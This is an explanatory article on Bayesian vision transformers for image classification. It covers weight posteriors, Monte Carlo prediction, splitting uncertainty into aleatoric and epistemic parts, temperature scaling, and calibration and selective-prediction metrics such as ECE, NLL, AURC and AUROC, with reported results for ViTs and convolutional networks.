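# Bayesian vision transformers for uncertainty-aware image classification

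## What does it mean to put a posterior on a vision transformer's weights?

A Bayesian vision transformer is an image classifier whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention layers. An ordinary ViT uses one set of weights to produce one set of class probabilities for an image. The Bayesian version draws several sets of weights from its distribution, runs the image through each resulting network, and averages their probabilities. Researchers build these models mainly to get reliable confidence estimates.

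In practice, the problem is that a classifier can be confident and wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the example of a model that is 95% confident in an incorrect class. Its user has no reason to question the answer, whereas low confidence would prompt them to check it before acting. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a diagnostic network pass cases to doctors when its confidence is low. This only works if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. *MedFormer-UR* (Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed, 2026) describes overconfidence as a frequent fault of medical vision transformers.

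*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a ViT that was trained on chest X-rays from one hospital and flagged a finding whenever its score passed a threshold tuned there. About 66% of the ViT's flags were false positives at the training hospital, 49% on images from Stanford and 63% on images from Hanoi. These figures do not measure overconfidence, since a low threshold on a rare finding produces many false alarms even from a model with accurate probabilities. But a radiologist who receives these flags still needs to know which ones to doubt.

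### How a vision transformer classifies an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT. Its ViT-Base model, with 12 layers and 86 million weights, is a convenient example.

The input image is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The network cuts it into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers. A learned matrix maps each list to a vector, the patch's embedding, which in ViT-Base also has 768 entries. The network places one more learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no patch and collects information for the final decision. The network then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors before they enter the first layer, because attention alone does not encode where each patch was in the image.

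Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between patches. The block multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, it computes

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV.$$

The dot product of one patch's query with another patch's key gives a score for how much the first patch should draw on the second. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, so each row of $A$ holds positive numbers that add up to one. The output for a patch is therefore a weighted average of the values of all patches. $D_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with $D_h$. ViT-Base runs 12 of these operations, called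 heads, in parallel with $D_h=64$, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The posterior is over the learned matrices, not the entries of $A$, which are often called "attention weights" but which the network computes afresh for every image.

The feed-forward block treats each vector separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth nonlinear function and maps the result back to 768. Before each block, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. After each block, a residual connection adds the block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. In symbols, a layer turns the sequence $z$ into

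$$z'=\mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(z))+z,\qquad z''=\mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{Norm}(z'))+z'.$$

After the twelfth layer, the network uses only the class token's vector. It normalises this vector, and a final linear layer, the head, converts it into one number per class, called a logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the largest probability is the model's confidence.

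Each transformer layer has about 2.4 million weights in its attention block and 4.7 million in its feed-forward block, while a head for ten classes has fewer than 8,000. A posterior over the head alone therefore covers far fewer weights than one over the whole network.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Practitioners usually train a ViT in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large general collection of images, and fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set for the user's task. A ViT depends on pretraining more than older designs do because it has to learn almost all spatial relations from examples, whereas a convolutional network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), their ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of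 similar size. With 14 million to 300 million pretraining images, the ViTs matched or outperformed the convolutional networks.

For fine-tuning, they replaced the pretrained head with a new one that had a row for each new class and all its weights set to zero, then trained the network further. Pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Pretraining their ViT-Large on 14 million images would take about 30 days on a cloud machine with eight TPUv3 cores, while fine-tuning on a set of pet photographs took 500 steps.

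Bayesian methods that repeat or slow down pretraining take a lot of compute, so it is appealing to start from someone else's pretrained network and introduce the posterior only at fine-tuning. This choice also has a Bayesian interpretation. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) note in *Position* that one can treat the pretrained model as a prior, meaning the distribution over the weights assumed before seeing the new data.

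### Bayes' rule for weights

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and $D$ for the training images $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. The modeller first chooses a prior $p(\theta)$, commonly a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes very large weights improbable. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights after seeing the training data:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(\theta)\,\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\,\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

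The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct labels of the training images. Weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior get a high posterior density, and the denominator scales the posterior so that its total probability is one.

Ordinary training searches only for the peak of the posterior. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) describe this as approximating the entire posterior with a single point. The approximation would lose almost nothing if the posterior were very narrow. They argue that it is usually wide, because a modern network has so many weights that many different settings fit the training set about equally well but give different predictions on new images.

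Computing the numerator for any one setting of the weights takes only a single run through the training set. The denominator is hard to compute because it adds up the same quantity over all possible settings (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). Even if each weight in ViT-Base could take only two values, there would be $2^{86{,}000{,}000}$ networks to evaluate, a number with about 26 million digits.

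Prediction runs into a second integral of the same kind. The probability of class $y$ for a new image $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta,$$

the average of the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. No formula solves this integral even when the posterior is a plain Gaussian, because each prediction passes through twelve layers of softmax, normalisation and other nonlinear functions. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, set out the standard way around both obstacles. A simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ replaces the posterior, and an average over $M$ random draws from it, a Monte Carlo estimate, replaces the integral:

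$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\theta_m),\qquad \theta_m\sim q(\theta).$$

Every draw is a complete network and requires one forward pass (one run of the network on the image). The random error of the average falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so halving it takes four times as many passes. The *Theory Guide* for Lightning UQ Box, a software library for uncertainty methods, suggests 5 to 50 draws at prediction time for one common type of Bayesian network.

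Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the task is to detect whether it does. Three networks drawn from the posterior assign pneumonia probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.30. A hospital using only the first network would see a nearly certain diagnosis, and one using only the third would get the wrong diagnosis with 70% confidence. Averaging the three gives (0.99 + 0.60 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.63, which favors the right diagnosis but is low enough to justify a second look.

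On this image, the first network still does better than the averaged prediction. Under the usual scoring rules, the averaged prediction is guaranteed only to score at least as well as its members do on average. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) states this guarantee for ensembles, but the argument holds for any average of predictions. If the score is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, where lower is better, the averaged prediction scores 0.46 and the three networks average 0.57.

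The prediction also depends on whether one averages probabilities or logits. Lightning UQ Box averages the logits and then applies the softmax, which in the pneumonia example would give 0.80 instead of 0.63, because the one very confident network has an outsized logit. Another shortcut is to use the mean network, in which every weight is set to its posterior mean. This needs only one forward pass but doesn't account for the width of the posterior.

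### Two kinds of uncertainty

Three networks that all gave 0.63 would produce the same average as the three that disagreed, but the source of the uncertainty would probably differ. When the networks agree, the problem is probably the image, which may be blurred or show a shadow that experts would interpret differently. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training images of the same kind would not remove it. When the networks disagree, the training data do not determine how to classify such an image, perhaps because they include few like it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and which more data could reduce. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) explain in *probly* that someone who knew the true class probabilities exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty but still could not predict the outcome with certainty.

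A common calculation separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the separate networks' predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. If three networks assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.30 to one of two classes, the total is 0.66 using natural logarithms, with 0.45 aleatoric and 0.21 epistemic. If all three assign 0.63, the total is still 0.66, but the epistemic part is zero. The epistemic part is always zero for an ordinary ViT because it is a single network.

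Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty require some caution. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that machine-learning researchers use both terms in several conflicting ways. *Position* (2025), a critique written with language-model agents in mind, discusses a case in which only two candidate models remain and they contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then high if defined as disagreement, but close to zero if defined as the number of remaining explanations. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also move. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as a second X-ray from another angle might, and Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. The split also depends on the approximation, since a $q(\theta)$ that is too narrow makes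 the networks agree and so hides epistemic uncertainty.

### Where the draws come from

Bayesian methods for ViTs differ mainly in how they obtain the networks to average. Variational inference uses optimisation to fit a simple distribution to the posterior, usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network, wide in the directions where the loss hardly changes. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time, so repeated passes over the same image give different predictions.

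Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through the possible weights and visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability. It uses only the numerator of Bayes' rule, so it avoids the impossible task of computing the denominator. Sommer and Rügamer argue that this approach should displace the others, and cite an experiment on a ViT with 22 million weights, about a quarter of the size of ViT-Base. A deep ensemble trains the same architecture separately several times, typically five to ten, and averages the predicted probabilities.

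Researchers disagree about whether the ensemble belongs in this list. Its inventors presented it in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov replied that it computes the same average, using a handful of points on different peaks to represent the posterior. They argued that the goal is to estimate the predictive integral well, and that more draws from around one peak add little because those networks make similar predictions. In their test on a small regression problem, they used 200 long Markov chains to get a nearly exact answer, and an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to it than a variational Gaussian did.

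The objection to calling an ensemble Bayesian is that it contains only peaks of the posterior. Adding members forever would not reproduce the true posterior, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* notes, and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the ensemble as "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method". Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, united ensembles and variational Bayesian methods in one mathematical theory, but Sommer and Rügamer hold that the ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. The experiments conflict as well. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared several methods with a Markov chain reference for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs,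 and found that modern methods built around a single peak came closer to the reference than ensembles did. That test used newer methods and a harder task than Wilson and Izmailov's, and neither test involved a ViT. Someone who only wants reliable probabilities doesn't need to settle whether an ensemble is Bayesian, because both approaches produce a set of predictions to average.

### Temperature scaling

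There is a much cheaper way to correct a network's confidence, and it needs no posterior. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. A $T$ above one brings the probabilities closer together. With two classes and $T=2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.55. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues chose $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on images held out from training. This score penalises low probability on the true class. The search takes a fraction of a second.

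In Guo and colleagues' 2017 experiments with convolutional networks, adjusting a single number cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. This casts some doubt on Wilson and Izmailov's claim that neglecting epistemic uncertainty is the fundamental cause of overconfidence, because the adjustment does not represent epistemic uncertainty. Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to larger networks, weaker regularisation, and continued training that improves accuracy but makes the probabilities less reliable.

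Temperature scaling cannot treat images differently according to how familiar they are, since it uses the same $T$ for every image. When Wieczorek and colleagues applied it to the mean network of a ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.6% to 2.8%. However, the share of images that the model could answer while keeping its error rate at 1% did not improve, going from 52.8% to 51.9%. The method also assumes that the held-out images resemble the ones met in use, which may not hold when a classifier moves to a new hospital.

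## How is the quality of a classifier's uncertainty measured?

The usual measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one runs the classifier on $n$ labelled test images and sorts the predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$, one then compares the share of correct predictions, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$:

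$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.6, and 26 are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, which many papers write as 8%.

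The absolute value removes the direction of the error. In this example the classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also report a signed ECE, which keeps the sign of each gap. Here it is −0.06 + 0.02 = −0.04, and the negative value means the classifier is overconfident on average. The signed ECE always equals overall accuracy minus average confidence (0.74 − 0.78 in the example), so the choice of bins doesn't affect it. However, opposite errors cancel. If 30 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, the signed ECE would be zero, while the ordinary ECE would rise to 0.12. In Seligmann and colleagues' experiments with convolutional and text models, the two measures were usually close in size because most models were almost always overconfident or almost always underconfident.

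### How bins and accuracy distort ECE

Researchers commonly sort predictions by confidence into 15 bins of equal width. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that modern networks tend to be highly confident, so most predictions fall into the few highest-confidence bins and determine nearly the whole score.

Wide bins can hide errors because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin offset each other. Putting all 100 predictions from the example into one bin would lower the ECE from 0.08 to 0.04. Narrow bins can inflate the ECE because each contains few images, so its accuracy fluctuates by chance, and these fluctuations count as miscalibration when the absolute value is taken. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this inflation with a simulated model that was perfectly calibrated by construction.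 They gave it confidences like those of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured its calibration error a million times with 15 equal-width bins, using a variant that squares the gaps. The measured error was systematically above its true value of zero. Bins with equal numbers of images gave less biased results.

The size of this chance error depends on accuracy. In a bin of 100 images, the observed accuracy typically differs from the true one by about 0.03 if the true accuracy is 0.9, and by about 0.05 if it is 0.5. A less accurate model can therefore get a worse ECE even when it is equally well calibrated. This affected the comparison of convolutional networks on ImageNet in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021). After temperature scaling, whether the more accurate networks had better or worse ECE depended on the number of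 bins.

Newer work has not solved this problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) still reports that binned estimates are highly sensitive to implementation choices, and notes that no estimator can reliably recover the true calibration error from a finite sample without further assumptions. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a trained classifier that learns how the stated probabilities should change, but its estimate depends on how well that classifier learns. A small difference in ECE between two models means little unless the bins are the same and the accuracies are similar.

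### Negative log-likelihood and Brier score

A useless model can have a perfect ECE. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a 10% probability on every image is right one time in ten, exactly as often as its confidence implies. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score need no bins and give this model a poor result:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c}\bigl(p(c\mid x_i)-\mathbb{1}[y_i=c]\bigr)^2.$$

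Here $\mathbb{1}[y_i=c]$ is one for the true class and zero for the others. Lower is better for both scores. With two classes, a correct prediction at 0.9 confidence adds 0.11 to the NLL sum and 0.02 to the Brier sum. A wrong prediction at 0.9 adds 2.30 and 1.62, and a wrong one at 0.999 adds 6.91 and 2.00. The NLL has no upper limit, so a few extremely confident mistakes can dominate it, while the Brier score cannot exceed 2. Some papers also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which makes it 100 times smaller on CIFAR-100.

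Both are proper scoring rules, so no other probabilities have a better expected score than the true ones. But they measure accuracy as well as calibration. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy in convolutional networks, and above 0.95 when each model used its best temperature. A Bayesian model with a better NLL may therefore just classify more images correctly.

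### Refusing the doubtful images

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and a person handles the rest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied two quantities from earlier work to deep networks. Coverage is the share of images that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example with 100 predictions, answering everything gives 100% coverage and a risk of 26%. Leaving out the 40 predictions with 0.6 confidence lowers coverage to 60% and risk to 20%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold produces the risk-coverage curve.

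For a hospital that can tolerate a fixed error rate, the most direct metric is coverage at that rate, meaning the largest share of images the model can answer without exceeding it. Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a procedure that uses labelled images to choose the confidence threshold. They tested it on a convolutional network that misclassified about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 images, setting a target error rate of 1% to be met with 99.9% probability. On separate test images, the network answered 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong. The guarantee holds only for new images from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

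High overall accuracy does not ensure good coverage. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, evaluated 523 ImageNet classifiers. One ViT could answer 47% of the images at 99% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage because too many of its most confident predictions were wrong.

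An ideal model would rank all its correct predictions above all its wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) that such a model could answer a share of images equal to its accuracy without a mistake. The ViT-Base that Wieczorek and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 was 87.2% accurate, so with perfect ranking it could have answered 88% of the images at 1% risk. It actually answered 52.8%. Ambiguous images make perfect ranking unattainable in practice, but the comparison shows how much a better ranking could help.

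Researchers often summarise the whole curve by its area, called AURC, where lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If 100 images are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about 0.052 to the area and one in 51st place adds about 0.007, because selective risk divides by the number of answers so far. Traub and colleagues divide by the total number of images instead, so the error in first place adds twice as much as the one in 51st, rather than more than seven times as much. Their measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

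### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 100 predictions in the example have an AUROC of only 0.59, because 12 of the 26 errors have the higher confidence of 0.9.

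Galil and colleagues give an example in which the better-calibrated model is worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Model B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.40 and its AUROC is 1. Model A is better for a user who needs an answer every time, but Model B is better for one who can leave the 60% of cases with low confidence unanswered, because its remaining answers are all correct.

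Researchers disagree about using AUROC to compare models. Ashukha and colleagues reject it for comparing error detection across models because each model makes different mistakes, so the detection problem differs from model to model. Galil and colleagues favour it because differences in accuracy affect it less than they affect AURC. Both points are compatible with reporting AUROC next to accuracy. A high AUROC means that a model's errors tend to have higher uncertainty than its correct predictions, but it does not measure how many errors the model makes.

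### Why temperature scaling can fix ECE but not refusals

Refusals depend only on the order of the confidences. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change this order, because a larger gap between the two logits gives a higher confidence at any temperature. Wieczorek and colleagues applied temperature scaling to an image-and-text transformer on NLVR2, a test in which a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The ECE fell from 5.9% to 1.2%, but coverage at 1% risk stayed at 17.1%.

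With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another has 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. The second has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.52 and 0.49, so the model would now refuse the second image first. The second image's top probability falls further because both of its other classes gain substantially when the distribution is flattened.

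Studies disagree on how much this reordering helps. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling consistently improved AUROC across their ImageNet models. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling left selective prediction largely unchanged for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, while ensembles of five networks improved it most. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues concluded that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors. Temperature scaling can reorder predictions more with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with CIFAR-100's 100, which may explain part of the difference.

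Wieczorek and colleagues trained a very small ViT, with 1.8 million weights, on CIFAR-10 using IVON, an optimiser that learns a mean and a variance for every weight. Their results, averaged over ten training runs, show that the best-ranked method can depend on the metric.

| Prediction method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 79.9% | 6.9% | 0.63 | 26.6% |
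| Mean network with temperature scaling | 79.9% | 1.1% | 0.58 | 27.7% |
| Average of two draws from the posterior | 78.3% | 2.8% | 0.64 | 22.6% |

Averaging two draws gives a clearly better ECE than the unscaled mean network, but worse accuracy and coverage and a slightly worse NLL. Two draws are too few to judge posterior averaging. The temperature-scaled network has by far the best ECE, but its gain in coverage is only about one percentage point, with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.7 points.

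### Test sets with different images

A classifier can score well on any of these metrics when the test images resemble the training set, but poorly on other images. Researchers therefore repeat the measurements on datasets that differ from the training images in a known way.

| Test set | Comparison data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 | Synthetic corruptions at five severities |
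| ImageNet-C | ImageNet | Blur, pixelation, compression and other corruptions at five severities |
| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | New images, collected and labelled by nearly the same procedure |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | Art, cartoons, drawings and sculptures of 200 of the classes |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Images from 200 classes, selected because a convolutional ResNet-50 found them hard |
| WILDS | Training images within each WILDS dataset | New places and sources, such as another hospital or wildlife camera |
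| RETINA | Retina scans | Scans from another country, or of more severe disease |
| Places365 | ImageNet | Scenes that belong to none of the training classes |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | House numbers, which belong to none of the training classes |

The corruption sets let researchers follow the same image as its quality declines, but the damage is artificial. Seligmann and colleagues chose WILDS for their study of Bayesian methods because its shifts come from real applications. One of its datasets, Camelyon17, contains tissue images for cancer detection, with test images from a different hospital. They found that much of the drop in performance on Camelyon17 came from batch normalisation, a component common in convolutional networks, rather than from the new images. A standard ViT uses layer normalisation instead, so results for convolutional networks on this dataset may not apply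 to it. Comparing architectures on ImageNet-A also requires care. Its images were hard for one particular convolutional network, and a ViT may do better partly because it makes different mistakes.

In most of these datasets, the correct answer is still one of the classes the model knows. In *PLEX*, a study of many kinds of reliability in large pretrained models, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) call this covariate shift when the images change but the relation between image and label does not. Places365 and SVHN are different because every answer the model can give is wrong. Measuring calibration on these images alone would be of little use, so researchers test whether the model is less confident on them than on familiar images, and report an AUROC for separating the two groups. Ashukha and colleagues accept this use of AUROC because the two groups are the same for every model.

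### What a fair comparison needs

A Bayesian ViT and its baseline should start from the same pretrained network or reach similar accuracy. Otherwise, a better NLL, Brier score or coverage may come from better features rather than from the posterior. When accuracies differ, researchers should report both accuracy and calibration, since a small gain in calibration may not be worth a loss of accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, one with an error rate eight percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty for errors and refusals as long as the user refused no more than 70% of the images.

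Every method in the comparison, including the Bayesian one, should also use temperature scaling. When Ashukha and colleagues applied it to several convolutional networks, ordinary networks matched variational inference, the Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo dropout on log-likelihood in most cases. Temperature scaling can also reverse a ranking. For ensembles of a convolutional ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image worsened the log-likelihood without temperature scaling but improved it with temperature scaling. To avoid scoring on the same images used to fit the temperature, they fitted it on one half of the test set, scored on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits.

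Methods should also be compared using similar amounts of computation. Predicting with 50 posterior samples takes as many forward passes as predicting with an ensemble of 50 networks, though the ensemble takes far more computation to train. Ashukha and colleagues measured how many separately trained networks an ensemble would need to match each method. Most of the popular alternatives averaged dozens of predictions but did no better than an ensemble of a few networks. The study used convolutional models, but the same comparison can be made for ViTs.

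Results from a single training run are especially unreliable at low risk levels. A model that answers 40% of 10,000 test images at 0.5% risk makes only 20 errors, so a few images can change the result noticeably. On NLVR2, Wieczorek and colleagues' mean network had an average coverage of 8.5% at 0.5% risk over five runs, and averaging two draws gave 10.7%. The standard errors were 2.7 and 2.1 points, too large to establish a difference. Results also depend on how the training settings were chosen. Wieczorek and colleagues tuned theirs for AURC, which may favour selective prediction over calibration.

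Nobody should use the shifted test images to choose the temperature, the prior or any other setting. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark covering weather, translation and vehicle motion, uses information about the shift only to analyse results, because someone deploying a model cannot know in advance how conditions will change. Minderer and colleagues similarly fitted each temperature on 20% of the clean ImageNet validation images, then excluded the corrupted copies of those images from the ImageNet-C test.

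## How well calibrated is an ordinary vision transformer?

An ordinary ViT has an ECE of roughly 1% to 4% on ImageNet, depending on the trained model and the study, and temperature scaling can bring the higher figure down to about 2%. A Bayesian version therefore has little room to improve calibration on images like those it was trained on. There was more room for improvement in 2017, when the most accurate networks had some of the least reliable probabilities.

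### From overconfident convolutional networks to early ViTs

Guo and colleagues tested convolutional networks on six image datasets and other networks on four text datasets. Most had an ECE between 4% and 10%, measured with 15 bins. On ImageNet, the ECE was 6.3% for a 161-layer DenseNet and 5.5% for a 152-layer ResNet. Older and smaller networks were often better calibrated. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet.

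Their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Raising the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts an image's loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the predicted class. In one run on CIFAR-100, the last part of training reduced the test error from 29% to 27% but worsened the NLL on test images, and the most accurate version of the network was overconfident.

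Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the two ImageNet networks to 2.0% and 1.9%. A more flexible correction, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix, overfitted the held-out images and raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared several families of newer classifiers on 40,000 ImageNet images, computing ECE with 100 bins that held equal numbers of images. One ViT with an error rate of 19.4% had an ECE of 1.0%, and a larger one with an error rate of 11.8% had an ECE of 1.7%. At any given accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets that was also extensively pretrained. As images were corrupted more heavily, ECE rose more slowly for ViTs than for most other families. MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without attention or the usual convolutions, did about as well as ViTs. Neither model size nor the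 amount of pretraining fully explained the differences, so Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture mattered. They speculated that the spatial assumptions built into convolutional networks were part of the reason.

### Newer models are often underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six pretrained models on 90% of the ImageNet validation images and used the other 10% to fit corrections. Its ViT-Base was 81.8% accurate and had an ECE of 3.8%, which temperature scaling reduced to 2.1%. The uncorrected ECE is higher than the 2021 figures even though the paper used only 15 bins, and coarser bins tend to lower the ECE. Differences in the ViTs' training are a more likely explanation than binning.

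Three newer models, BEiT, EVA and ConvNeXt, were more accurate than this ViT but had a higher ECE, and all three were underconfident on ImageNet. BEiT and EVA are vision transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. It was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%, below the ViT's corrected ECE.

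Underconfidence matters for Bayesian methods because averaging the predictions of several networks tends to lower confidence. The top probability of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the networks' top probabilities. Averaging can therefore improve the calibration of an overconfident ViT and worsen that of an underconfident one, unless the modeller also adjusts the temperature.

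On ImageNet-C, the ECE of the older models (the ViT, a ResNet and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows) rose as the corruption became more severe, while that of the three newer models fell. On the newly collected photographs of ImageNet-V2, the ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones.

Much of this apparent robustness arises because underconfidence on clean images offsets the overconfidence that corruption adds. Suppose a model is 86% accurate on clean images with an average confidence of 77%, and corruption reduces these figures to 70% and 69%. The gap shrinks from nine points to one, although the model has only become less accurate. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an underconfident convolutional family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, and argued that such models are simply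 biased towards a high level of shift. Cancellation does not explain all of the robustness, however, because the newer models in Hekler and colleagues' tests kept a lower ECE than the older ones after temperature scaling, even under severe shifts.

### Training choices that change calibration

Label smoothing is one possible cause of the underconfidence. It takes a small part of the true class's target of 1 and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and 5% smoothing, the true class has a target of 0.955 and each other class has 0.005, so the network learns to be less confident. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in the 2021 study whose training included label smoothing. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause in the newer models, which also differ in pretraining, data augmentation and architecture.

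Minderer and colleagues trained a convolutional EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on how badly the test images were corrupted. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. They recommend training without smoothing and correcting the confidence afterwards.

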